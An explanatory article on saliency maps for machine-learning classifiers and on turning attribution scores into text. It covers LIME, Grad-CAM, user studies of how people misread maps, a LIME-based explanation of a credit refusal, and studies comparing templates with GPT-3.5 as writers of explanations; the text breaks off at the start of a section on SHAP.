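# Text explanations that accompany saliency maps

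## What a saliency map shows, what it leaves out, and how LIME makes one

A saliency map uses colour to mark how much each part of an input counted in a model's decision. On a photograph it is usually a coloured overlay, strongest on the pixels that mattered most, and on a sentence it is a coloured background behind each word. The colours represent attribution scores, one number for each pixel, region, word or table column. Researchers also call saliency maps heat maps, and use them mostly on neural networks, which have too many internal weights for a person to read. Some systems add a textual explanation, which is one or more sentences that give a reason for the decision.

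Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *TextCAM* that if a saliency map marks the beak when a classifier names a bird's species from a photograph, the reader still cannot tell whether the beak's shape, colour or texture mattered. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) met the same problem with a real map in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their classifier answered "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker, and the map marked the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether colour or shape had decided the answer. They add that maps for bird photographs almost always mark the head or upper body, whatever the species.

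Zhao and colleagues also built a case where the right answer is known. They trained two small classifiers on top of one image network, one to tell cubes from balls and the other to tell red from blue. For a picture of a red ball, the two maps were nearly identical because both marked the ball, even though one decision rested on shape and the other on colour. This result is hard to dispute, though the demonstration used only two pictures.

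### What highlighting cannot express

*Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) lists three things that highlighting can express only in part or not at all: the value of a feature, the relevance of something absent, and the relation between two highlighted parts.

The beak example illustrates a problem with feature values, which a saliency map doesn't show. Rabold and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises emotions in faces. A map can mark the eye, but the emotion depends on whether the eye is wide open or the lid is tight. Other properties have no particular location to mark. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the sepia covers the whole picture, and no patch accounts for the label more than another.

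It is even harder for a saliency map to show that something's absence affected the score. The lack of a weapon might keep a classifier from labelling a man "terrorist", but the image has no pixels for the missing weapon that the map could highlight. Many maps do use a second colour for evidence against a class, so the flower in the man's hand could turn blue, but this would show that the flower lowered the score, not that the missing weapon did. This limit applies more to images than to attribution in general. In a table of a patient's symptoms, "no fatigue" can be an entry with its own score.

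A saliency map does not show how the parts it marks are related. Suppose a map marks a green block and a blue block. The classifier may require only that both are in the picture, or it may require the green one to be on top of the blue one. The map marks the same two blocks in either case.

### How LIME and other methods produce a map

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one decision by altering the input many times and fitting a simple linear model to the changes in output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to work with any classifier (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016), and it needs only the classifier's outputs.

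For an image, LIME first uses a segmentation program to divide the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. It makes many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, runs every copy through the classifier and records the probability of the class in question. LIME then fits a linear model that predicts these probabilities from a row of ones and zeros, which shows whether each superpixel was kept (1) or greyed out (0). The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The model's coefficients are the attribution scores for the superpixels.

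"Fitting" here means choosing the coefficients that make a weighted squared loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

The original picture is $x$, an altered copy is $z$, and $z'$ is that copy's row of ones and zeros. The classifier's output for the copy is $f(z)$, and the linear model's prediction is $g(z')$. The copy's weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ measures the distance between copy and original and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation readable, LIME uses only a fixed number $K$ of superpixels. It picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

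A toy case with two superpixels, A and B, and equal weights for all samples shows the arithmetic:

| A | B | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.9 |
| on | off | 0.8 |
| off | on | 0.3 |
| off | off | 0.2 |

Switching A on raises the output by 0.6 whether B is off (from 0.2 to 0.8) or on (from 0.3 to 0.9). Switching B on raises it by 0.1 whether A is off or on. The output is 0.2 when both patches are grey, so the linear model $0.2+0.6A+0.1B$ reproduces all four outputs and the loss is zero. The map would colour A strongly and B faintly.

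If the classifier instead needs both patches, its output is 0.9 with both on and 0.2 in the other three cases. The best linear fit gives A and B a weight of 0.35 each, with a constant of 0.025, and misses each of the four outputs by 0.175. The map shows two equally coloured patches, as it would for a classifier that added up two independent pieces of evidence. The loss measures the misfit, but the map does not show it. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation even close to the input, and they suggest estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user.

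An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much a reader adds to a LIME map. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" as its top answer for a photograph that contained an acoustic guitar. The patches that LIME kept covered the fretboard, and they concluded that the fretboard explained the mistake. LIME had supplied only coefficients for some patches. The researchers recognized the fretboard themselves, and someone who knew nothing about guitars would have had only the patches.

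To make a gradient-based map, a program computes how fast the class score would change if each pixel's value changed slightly, and colours the pixel accordingly. Unlike LIME, this method doesn't use altered copies of the image. A widely used refinement, Integrated Gradients, adds up these gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The basic version gives fine detail but a lot of speckle, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such maps too noisy to read and trust.

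Class activation maps instead use the inside of the network. Near its end, an image network holds a stack of coarse grids, called channels, each of which responds to a visual pattern. The map for a class is the sum of these channels, each weighted by how much it counts towards that class. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, derives the weights from gradients. Adding up the channels loses the information about which pattern was present.

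### How people misread maps without text

Maps do help with some questions. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. The training pictures had snow behind every wolf and behind none of the huskies. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Before seeing the LIME maps, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students saw the same ten pictures both times, so a second look may account for part of the change.

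In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a stricter test with 1,150 participants in separate groups. Participants studied a classifier's outputs, with or without maps, then predicted its outputs on new pictures without maps. On a similar husky and wolf task, the group that had learned from Grad-CAM maps was 1.34 times as accurate as the group without maps. On a leaf task that non-experts find hard, the groups with the best methods were 1.13 times as accurate. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, where the classifier got half of the chosen pictures wrong, no method did better than no map at all. How hard it was to work out *what* a marked region stood for seemed to predict these failures better than the usual measures of how well a map fits the model. This is consistent with the beak example. In the wolf task, the answer is a location, the background,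 which a map can show well.

However, people can misread a saliency map even when they only have to judge which part of an image mattered. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes networks trained on photographs with a caption printed in the image, so that a network could learn from the object, the caption or both. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed roughly which of the two each had used. Fifty crowdworkers then used the maps to rate how important the object and the caption had been. They correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident in wrong answers about as often as in right ones.

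Achtibat and colleagues found something similar with a thick black border around the picture, which one of their two classifiers had learned to use. Participants had to decide from the explanation whether the border had influenced the prediction. With Integrated Gradients, they recognised a real influence 53.7% of the time and correctly ruled one out 49.7% of the time, yet this group reported the highest confidence. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. The researchers' own method, which splits the map by internal feature and adds example pictures of what each feature responds to, had the best results, 89.1% and 72.6%, but participants rated it the least clear. Information about what a classifier responds to can therefore help people even when they find it hard to understand, at least in a test designed by the method's inventors.

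Maps also shift readers' attention. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to study twelve example pictures, then predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a similar new one. Participants who saw maps on the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The maps changed people's reasons more than their accuracy. Among participants who saw maps, 83.9% of the features they named were things a map can mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% among those without maps, who mentioned colour and background more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that a map may draw its reader away from contrast or lighting, which can affect the network but have no location in the picture.

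When the input is text, people misread saliency maps partly because of how the words look. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, coloured the words of 150 short reviews at random and asked 50 crowdworkers how important a given word had been to the model. Only the colour indicated the correct answer. Across 7,500 ratings, the crowdworkers nonetheless rated short words as less important, and capital letters and a word's grammatical role also affected their ratings. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports the same word-length effect for Wikipedia sentences and a different attribution method, so the effect is probably not specific to the first study.

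A saliency map can also mislead people who read its colours correctly. In the experiments of *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, participants tended to believe that a prediction was correct once they had an explanation for it. Agreeing with a model when its prediction is wrong is called over-reliance.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people and is easy to confuse with faithfulness. The user studies add a third quality, simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output from the explanation. Colin and colleagues call this "predicting the predictor".

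The wolf classifier shows how plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness for prediction differ. Suppose it outputs "wolf" for a husky on snow, and someone explains this with the animal's pointed ears and grey coat. That explanation is plausible but false, and a reader who believes it will expect "wolf" for a wolf on grass, where the classifier outputs "husky". "The ground is bright" is faithful and lets the reader predict the next output, though it sounds like a poor reason to call an animal a wolf. If every snowy picture in the test also contains bare trees, "there are bare trees" will let the reader predict perfectly without being faithful. A printout of all the classifier's weights would be completely faithful, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the outputs.

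A saliency map can help users without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented heat map over text that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs whose maps mark punctuation, and would make better decisions, although the scores have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test of faithfulness that needs no human judges, which is to erase the parts of the input with the highest scores and see whether the output changes. They also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, and would rather measure faithfulness by degree.

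### Two routes to text

Verbalisation, one way to get a textual explanation, turns existing attribution scores into sentences. A program can fill slots in a fixed sentence, or a language model can write the text; an early example explains a credit refusal from a table of LIME scores. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) uses the term explainer-faithfulness for how accurately such a text reports the scores. A text fails if it cites a word that is not in the input, or presents evidence against a class as evidence for it. The term does not cover whether the scores themselves are faithful to the model. In the toy case above, "patch A raised the probability by 0.6" would pass, but the reader would still not know what about patch A had mattered.

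The other route is to train a text generator on descriptions written by experts, as the developers of one hip-fracture system did with a radiologist's descriptions of X-rays. The generated text can include shapes, textures and positions because the experts' descriptions did. Jacovi and Goldberg give generators that learn from human explanations as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. The generator learns what an expert would write about a similar image, so its text may correctly describe a fracture line that played no part in the classifier's decision.

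## From a LIME table to sentences: a credit refusal

Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the LIME scores for one refused credit application into a short text, then tested whether people understood the text better than the scores. (NLG, or natural language generation, is the production of text by computer.) The scores belong to columns of a table, such as the applicant's savings, and not to regions of an image. This makes the writing much easier because, unlike a superpixel on a bird's beak, each column already has a name and a value that a program can put straight into a sentence, such as "savings account" and "less than 100".

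### From loan records to nine scores

The records come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a public dataset that describes 1,000 people by 20 attributes and labels each person a good or bad credit risk. Forrest and colleagues chose credit because people are used to machines making credit decisions. They dropped columns that were out of date, contained personal information, had little to do with the outcome, or overlapped with another column. Nine columns appear in the explanation.

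They trained a neural network with three hidden layers and held out the first fifty people, so that they could explain decisions about cases the network had never seen. The network was right 73.7% of the time, which is weak because 700 of the 1,000 people are good risks, so always answering "good" would be right about 70% of the time.

Forrest and colleagues wanted a refusal that the applicant might reasonably contest, so they looked for someone who was refused by the network but labelled positive in the data. The applicant they chose may not fit that description. In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, only one of the first fifty records matches the applicant's nine values, and it is labelled "bad". If that copy is correct, the refusal was correct too. This would not change the scores, and the survey did not ask whether the refusal was justified.

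LIME then scored the nine columns much as it scores the superpixels of an image. A positive score favours giving credit, and a negative score favours refusing it. The table below shows the rounded scores and each one's share of the total, ignoring signs.

| Column and value | LIME score | Share of total | How the text describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current account: in debit | −0.409 | 39.6% | greatest contribution, refuse |
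| Assets: none known | −0.164 | 15.9% | important, refuse |
| Savings account: less than 100 | −0.152 | 14.7% | important, refuse |
| Housing: free | +0.089 | 8.6% | minor, give |
| Duration: 24 (months) | −0.077 | 7.5% | minor, refuse |
| Credit history: delayed payments | +0.061 | 5.9% | minor, give |
| Other credit: none | +0.040 | 3.8% | minor, give |
| Credit value: 4870 | −0.034 | 3.3% | minor, refuse |
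| Purpose: car (new) | +0.008 | 0.7% | minor, give |

### How the program wrote the text

The program follows a standard sequence in natural language generation. It plans the content and its order, chooses the wording, and then produces grammatical sentences. Forrest and colleagues handled the planning and wording with templates, which are fixed sentences with slots that a program fills. They used a software library called SimpleNLG to produce the final sentences and paragraphs.

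Each row of LIME's output contains a column name, a value and a score. The name and value fill slots in a sentence. The sign of the score determines whether the sentence ends with "to refuse credit" or "to give credit", and its size determines where the column appears in the text and whether it is described as important or minor.

The finished text begins with the decision to refuse credit. It then gives the total influence of all the columns as 81.0% towards refusal and 19.0% towards credit. Next it lists the current account, "in debit", as the greatest single contribution, with 40% of the "whole decision", followed by assets and savings as other important variables. The last two sentences list the minor influences, first the two that favoured refusal and then the four that favoured credit.

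Forrest and colleagues say the order runs from the most influential column to the least, but the grouping breaks this order. Free housing has the fourth-largest score but comes after the credit value, whose score is less than half as large. Since the text gives a number only for the current account, readers cannot tell that housing counted for more than the length of the loan, or how far apart "important" and "minor" are. The dividing line must lie between 0.152 and 0.089, but the paper does not give the rule.

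Even so, the text does well on explainer-faithfulness, meaning that it reports the scores accurately. It names all nine columns and gives the correct value and direction for each. This includes the odd finding that delayed payments counted in the applicant's favour, which a writer relying on common sense might have reversed.

The text may still be wrong about the applicant, because its words for the values come from the dataset's code table. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the same data, reports "severe errors in the coding information" of the older version. In the corrected version, a higher property code means more valuable property, but the older table uses the highest code, 4, for people with no known property. If the codes are unchanged, the applicant with "none known" under assets had the most valuable kind. The network would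 have made the same decision, since it uses the codes, not their English labels, but a sentence that reported its score correctly would have given the applicant false information.

### What "40% of the whole decision" means

Forrest and colleagues do not print a formula for the percentages, but the scores reproduce all of them. The five negative scores add up to 0.836 and the four positive ones to 0.197, so the sizes of all nine add up to 1.033. The share that favours refusal is

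$$\frac{0.836}{1.033}\approx 0.81$$

and the current account's share is

$$\frac{0.409}{1.033}\approx 0.40.$$

The arithmetic is correct, but "40% of the whole decision" is too strong because the percentage depends on the denominator. The current account makes up 49% of the evidence for refusal (0.409 out of 0.836). If we subtract the evidence for credit, it makes up 64% of what remains (0.409 out of 0.639). A template could have used any of these percentages.

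More seriously, the weights in a linear fit may not correspond to shares of the decision. For the earlier toy classifier that needs both patches, LIME gives the two equal weights, so this template would credit each with 50% of the decision. Yet hiding either patch alone causes the full drop in output, from 0.9 to 0.2. A network can combine an overdraft and low savings in the same way, and neither the table nor the text shows how well the linear model fitted. Forrest and colleagues acknowledge in their review of methods that LIME explains a stand-in for the model.

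The percentages also leave out the linear model's constant, the starting value to which LIME adds the scores. Without it, readers can't tell how close the decision was. Suppose the network refuses credit when its output is below 0.5. The nine scores sum to −0.639. If the constant were 1.1 (a linear model can go above 1), the linear model's estimate for this applicant would be 0.46, a narrow refusal, and removing the effect of the overdraft would raise it to 0.87. If the constant were 0.7, the estimate would be 0.06, and removing the same effect would raise it only to 0.47, still a refusal. The text would be the same in both cases, but paying off the overdraft would help the applicant only in the first.

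"81.0% to refuse credit" is also easy to mistake for the network's confidence in the refusal. A more careful template would make a weaker claim that the scores support, namely that in LIME's approximation, the overdraft lowered the score for credit more than any other value did.

### What 39 readers understood

Forrest and colleagues recruited 39 people through social media for an unsupervised web survey that took about ten minutes. Because of a software error, the groups were uneven, with 16 people seeing the table of scores and 23 seeing the text. Thirty-one were men. All but four participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were probably more comfortable with a table of decimals than most loan applicants. Everyone saw the same single decision and answered the same seven questions.

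In the results below, ratings run from 1 to 5, and the other figures are proportions of correct answers. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions worked equally well.

| Question | Table | Text | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | 3.13 | 3.96 | 0.399 |
| Which variable had the most influence? | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.622 |
| Which variables favoured credit? | 0.90 | 0.64 | < 0.0001 |
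| Which variables favoured refusal? | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.113 |
| Was the decision close? (1 is correct) | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.037 |
| Own understanding of the decision | 3.63 | 4.35 | 0.043 |
| Trust in a decision with this explanation | 4.06 | 4.35 | 0.471 |

People who read the text thought they understood the decision better, but their answers to questions testing that understanding did not confirm this. They were clearly worse at picking out the variables that favoured credit, and better only at recognising that the decision was not close. Trust was high in both groups and did not differ significantly.

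Neither result in the text's favour is strong. With seven tests, there is a fair chance of getting a p-value below 0.05 by luck. The usual strict correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.007 here, and both p-values (0.037 and 0.043) are well above that.

The result in the table's favour is statistically significant, but its p-value is probably too small. Since 90% of 16 people is not a whole number, the proportions must be based on individual choices, several for each participant. One person's choices tend to be correlated, because someone who misreads the last sentence of the text will get several variables wrong at once. If each participant had been counted only once, a difference between 0.90 and 0.64 would give a p-value of around 0.07. The text may well have made the favourable variables harder to find, but 39 people and one decision are not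 enough to be sure.

### Did the sentences make the difference?

Forrest and colleagues included every variable in both versions so that only the presentation would differ, but the text also gave the decision and the two totals, neither of which was in the table. Anyone who had read "81.0% to refuse credit, versus 19.0% to give credit" could answer the question about closeness without considering the nine variables. Someone with the table had to add up positive and negative numbers, most of them printed to sixteen or more decimal places. Adding a row of totals to the table might have helped as much as the sentences did.

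The marking of that question is also doubtful. Forrest and colleagues counted "disagree strongly" as the correct response to the suggestion that the decision was close, but as the two possible constants showed, we can't tell from the scores how close it was. The text group may have been better at giving the answer the percentages suggested, without knowing any more about the network.

Unlike the text, the table showed the size of every score, and readers could find the variables that favoured credit by looking for numbers without a minus sign. In the text, all four appear in the final sentence, labelled "minor". Some readers may have decided that minor influences didn't count, or refused to believe that delayed payments could help an applicant, but the survey could not show whether either happened. Forrest and colleagues blame information overload. They had named every variable to keep the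 text close to the table, and they concluded that a text should mention only the important causes.

Naming fewer variables would make the text easier to read but would remove information. If this program had mentioned only its three "important or greater" columns, which all pointed towards refusal, the applicant would not have learned that anything counted in favour of the loan. A short text would need to include at least the strongest opposing factor to represent the scores fairly.

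Forrest and colleagues were also dissatisfied with their questions. Three of the questions asked participants to identify causes but not to reason about them, and answering the question about favourable variables may have helped people answer the next one, about unfavourable variables. They proposed more precise and more independent questions, particularly one asking whether the decision should be challenged. They also wanted to test more than one decision, other types of model such as decision trees, and other types of explanation, including counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an application that would have got a different decision. They fairly described their work as a scoping study.

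### Later tests with credit decisions

The same four researchers later tested some of these proposals. In *Are Contrastive Explanations Useful?*, Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2021) gave crowdworkers three refused loan applications and asked them to change each one as little as possible so that a neural network would accept it. This task is harder than reading a variable off a list, and it is close to what a refused applicant would want to do.

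One group saw the attribution scores as a table with a generated text, a second saw the table with a bar chart, and a third saw only the application. Each group had about 60 cases. The success rates were 63% with the text, 65% with the bar chart and 67% with no explanation, and these differences are not significant. People who saw the text still rated their understanding of how the decision was made at 4.10 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.63 for those who had no explanation, though the researchers did not test this difference for significance.

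Forrest and colleagues think that participants managed without help because they already knew what lenders like, such as a high income and a good credit grade. The first study had used credit because it was familiar, but here that familiarity made the explanations harder to evaluate. The task may also have measured understanding poorly. People who saw a counterfactual only had to copy its values to succeed, yet between 59% and 67% did so, depending on the version, which suggests that many were not paying attention or had not understood what they saw.

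The counterfactuals did help people make smaller changes. People who saw them ended up with applications close to the network's threshold of 0.5. People who saw attribution scores ended up further above it, and people who saw no explanation ended up furthest above. An applicant can learn from attribution scores which columns to change but not by how much, even when the scores are written out as sentences.

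*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports a much larger experiment on credit decisions, with 8,860 British adults. It found a similar gap between how people felt and how they performed. The experiment compared tables only with other tables, so it didn't test prose. But participants had to say whether a decision should be challenged, which Forrest and colleagues had wanted to ask. They judged five invented decisions, three of them wrong, and earned money for correct answers.

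The comparison group saw all the data available to the algorithm, but not how it used them. A second group saw only the columns that the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction, which is roughly what a LIME table contains. The second group was better at naming the most important column (about 85% against 67%) and more confident about challenging a wrong decision (78% against 72%), but it judged fewer decisions correctly (79% against 82%). It did slightly better when the algorithm had used incorrect data about the applicant, and much worse when the algorithm had ignored something relevant. When the algorithm ignored an income of £280,000 and refused credit, only about 40% of the second group challenged the refusal, compared with 51% of the comparison group.

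People who also saw the algorithm's exact rule did worst, with 75% correct overall. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who learn how an algorithm decides may start checking whether it followed its own logic and stop asking whether that logic is good. Forrest and colleagues' text could have the same effect, because it lists the nine columns the network used and leaves out those the researchers had removed, including how long the applicant had been in their job.

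## Templates, trained generators and language models that put scores into words

The nine scores of the credit application fitted into one short text, but a film review may have eighty scored words, and a text that reported them all would be longer than the review. A program that describes a text classifier's scores therefore has to choose which words to mention. Feldhus and colleagues compared a search program that fills templates with a prompt for GPT-3.5, the language model behind ChatGPT in March 2023. Language models have improved so much that the GPT-3.5 results are out of date, but the definitions are still useful, and newer models make some of the same mistakes.

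### What a text about scores should contain

Feldhus and colleagues divide the work into three parts. A model $m$ classifies a text made up of the words $W=w_1,\dots,w_n$. An explainer $e$, such as LIME, gives each word a score, and the scores form the saliency map $S$. A verbaliser $v$ then writes a text $S_V$ from the words and their scores:

$$e(W,m)=S \qquad\qquad v(W,S)=S_V$$

The model does not appear in the second equation, so Feldhus and colleagues hold the verbaliser responsible only for explainer-faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the scores. They check whether the words it cites occur in the input and count how many of them are among the highest-scoring words.

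A text can report scores accurately and still be almost empty. "The word 'movie' counted towards this label" may be true and leave out everything that counted more. Feldhus and colleagues therefore also define coverage, which is the share of the total score that belongs to the words the text mentions:

$$\text{Coverage}(S_V)=\frac{\sum_i |v_i|}{\lVert S\rVert}$$

The $v_i$ are the scores of the mentioned words, and $\lVert S\rVert$ is the size of the whole map. One of their examples contains the phrase "definitely a girl movie", with scores of 0.75 for "definitely", 0.14 for "a", −0.31 for "girl" and 0.15 for "movie". The absolute values of these scores add up to 1.35. A text that names "definitely" and "girl" covers 1.06 of that, or 79%, and a text that names only "definitely" covers 56%. These percentages assume that $\lVert S\rVert$ is the sum of the absolute scores, but the formula doesn't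 specify the norm. With the other common norm, the square root of the sum of squares, the same two words would cover 127%, so the result would no longer be a share.

Coverage doesn't take into account whether a word counted for or against the label. A text claiming that "definitely" and "girl" both counted towards the label would also cover 79%, although "girl" counted against it. In their experiments, Feldhus and colleagues included only positive scores, because they were explaining only the label the classifier had chosen. In that version, "definitely" alone covers 0.75 out of 1.04, or 72%, and adding "girl" changes nothing. A program that maximises this version may therefore leave out opposing evidence, which the 2018 credit text did report.

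### How the template program chooses phrases

The simplest program would name the five highest-scoring words. Feldhus and colleagues thought that phrases would be easier to understand, so their program searches for phrases in two ways. One search moves a short window along the text and tries different selections of the words inside it, including selections with gaps. The other considers only unbroken runs of words. For film reviews, the program averages the scores in each selection and keeps selections whose average is above a threshold based on the highest scores in the text. For news articles, the threshold also takes the spread of the scores into account.

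In the four-word example, suppose the window holds three words and the program selects two at a time. "Definitely a" has an average score of 0.445, "definitely … girl" has 0.22, and "a … movie" has 0.145. The other two pairs, "a girl" and "girl movie", have negative averages. With a threshold of 0.4, the program keeps only "definitely a". This pair covers 66% of the absolute scores, less than the two strongest words would, and omits the only word that counted against the label. Any search for high averages tends to miss such words, because a negative score lowers the average of every phrase that contains it.

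The program then adds the highest-scoring single words, joins neighbours into longer phrases, and keeps the phrases with the most coverage. It inserts these into one of many handwritten templates, such as "{…} is the span that was most important". Once the scores existed, the program took less than two minutes on a desktop processor to write texts for 25,000 reviews.

Feldhus and colleagues call the templates "faithful by design" because the slots hold only words from the input. For their user test, though, they accepted any text that covered at least 15% of the positive scores, so an accurate text could leave out most of the evidence for the label.

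### What GPT-3.5 added and got wrong

In their prompt for GPT-3.5, Feldhus and colleagues put each word's score, rounded to two decimal places, in brackets after the word. When they had earlier tried separate lists of words and scores, the model matched words with the wrong scores more often. They gave the model the predicted label and asked it to explain the label briefly, based on the scores. They also told it that the explainer had computed the scores after the prediction, so the scores were not part of the classifier's input.

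GPT-3.5 wrote more freely than the templates allow and often explained why a word might fit the label, for example by linking certain words to positive emotions. Such associations appeared in 90% of its texts about news articles and 47.5% of those about film reviews. They make an explanation more plausible, but they come from GPT-3.5's general knowledge, not from the scores.

The model also made errors that a template cannot make. In one review it changed "good premise" to "bad premise", which reversed the reviewer's opinion. In a news article it described "group" and "growth" as important, although they had some of the lowest scores. It tended to omit function words such as "the", even when their scores were high. Where the label was "negative sentiment", it sometimes treated a negative score as evidence for that label instead of against it. It interpreted negative scores correctly for all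 the news articles, but for only 72.5% of the reviews.

### What ten participants could predict

Ten people with degrees in computational linguistics, and little or no experience with explanation methods, tried to predict the outputs of two classifiers. Both classifiers were versions of BERT, a widely used language model, and their scores came from Integrated Gradients. One sorted IMDb film reviews into positive and negative, and the other sorted AG News articles into four topics. Participants saw each text with one kind of explanation, guessed the classifier's label, and rated the explanation from 1 to 7.

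Feldhus and colleagues deliberately included many cases where the classifier was wrong, 25% of the reviews and 47% of the news articles.

| | Heat map | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: correct guesses | 90.75% | 87.5% | 94.06% |
| IMDb: correct guesses when the classifier was wrong | 74.49% | 63.90% | 84.65% |
| IMDb: ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| AG News: correct guesses | 79.83% | 79.50% | 77.60% |
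| AG News: correct guesses when the classifier was wrong | 70.17% | 69.37% | 64.53% |
| AG News: ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

All participants saw explanations, so there is no control group, but the number of wrong predictions gives a rough baseline. A participant who ignored the explanations and always recognised the true label would have matched the classifier 75% of the time on IMDb and 53% on AG News. Participants did considerably better than that with all three formats, so they must have learned something about the classifier from the explanations.

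Participants found the templates easier than heat maps on IMDb but not on AG News, and they predicted no better with the templates on either dataset.

GPT-3.5 had the best results on IMDb and the worst on AG News. One possible reason is that it sometimes wrote that a label seemed wrong, although the prompt didn't ask for this. It did so for 55% of the wrong predictions on IMDb and 23% on AG News, and almost never for correct ones. An IMDb review has only two possible labels, so a reader told that the label looks wrong can tell which one it was, while the same remark leaves three candidates among the four AG News topics. These doubts came from GPT-3.5's reading of the review, so some of its success on IMDb may be unrelated to how well it put the scores into words.

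Feldhus and colleagues replaced the label's name and close synonyms with a placeholder, but the label could still leak through, for example, a remark about positive emotions.

On AG News, participants rated GPT-3.5's texts the most helpful (5.63, against 5.26 for heat maps and 4.65 for templates) but guessed least accurately with them. The difference in accuracy is only about two percentage points, and Feldhus and colleagues report no significance test for it. Despite the higher ratings, there is no sign that GPT-3.5's texts helped people more than heat maps did on this task.

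Eight participants also filled in a questionnaire. They rated the templates as more concise than GPT-3.5's output (4.00 against 2.38 out of 5). They wanted summaries of the input (4.75) much more than numeric scores (2.38), although a summary of the review can omit the classifier entirely.

Feldhus and colleagues then replaced the human readers with T5, a language model that they trained to predict the classifier's output from the explanation alone. T5 predicted the output correctly for 94.3% of the reviews and 91.9% of the articles when the explanations came from templates, but for 81.3% and 69.2% when they came from GPT-3.5. They took this to confirm their doubts about how faithfully GPT-3.5 had reported the scores. However, T5 did hardly any better with GPT-3.5's texts when it also had the original review or article, even though it could reach 97.6% and 92.6% with the original alone. A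 well-trained predictor would have ignored an unhelpful explanation, so T5's training probably contributed to the low figures.

### Training a generator on descriptions of scores

A trained generator is an alternative to templates and prompts. For *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei asked eight computer science experts to write descriptions of bar charts of attribution scores. The charts came from LIME, Integrated Gradients and two other methods, and covered 40 datasets on subjects such as wine quality and house prices. Because the experts described the charts rather than the wines or houses, a generator trained on their texts learns to report scores, unlike one trained on a radiologist's descriptions of X-rays.

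Even experts found it hard to describe a chart accurately. Burton and colleagues collected 700 descriptions and kept only those that passed a manual check for accuracy and completeness. According to their introduction, the resulting dataset, TEXEN, has 496 pairs of scores and text, but the training, validation and test sets add up to 469, which would mean that a third of the descriptions failed.

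Before training, a program turned each set of scores into a line of text in a fixed format. The line listed the class probabilities, the top features with their scores, and which features were positive or negative. The program also replaced all names with codes, so that "sulphates" might become F6, and put the names back after the generator wrote its text. This let the generator apply what it had learned from one dataset to another. The codes also made it easy to create extra training examples, because shuffling them ten times produced ten versions of each description.

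Burton and colleagues trained several versions of T5 and of a similar language model, BART. They checked the sentences in 30 texts from each version of BART. The share of sentences that were wrong or made no sense ranged from 25% in the best version to 42% in the worst. The best version's 30 texts contained 180 sentences, an average of six per text, of which one or two were faulty.

Sentences about the prediction or the top features were usually right. Most errors were in sentences with phrases like "all the remaining features", which require keeping track of every feature already mentioned. Between 49% and 91% of those sentences contained an error, depending on the version. BART also misstated whether some individual features supported or opposed the label. For a house the classifier had labelled "Basic", it wrote that having a yard strongly favoured the label, when the yard had counted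 against it.

The models did better when Burton and colleagues trained them to answer one question at a time, such as which of the top four features were positive. T5 answered 91% of these questions correctly and BART 73%. A short program could answer all of them correctly from the scores and fill a template with the results. A trained generator offers more varied wording, but Burton and colleagues did not test whether this helps readers.

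### How often newer language models misreport scores

Recent work mostly uses general-purpose language models with a detailed prompt and no special training. The scores usually come from SHAP, which averages a feature's effect on the output over all possible combinations of the other features. SHAP's results for tabular data have the same form as LIME's, so putting them into words is the same task.

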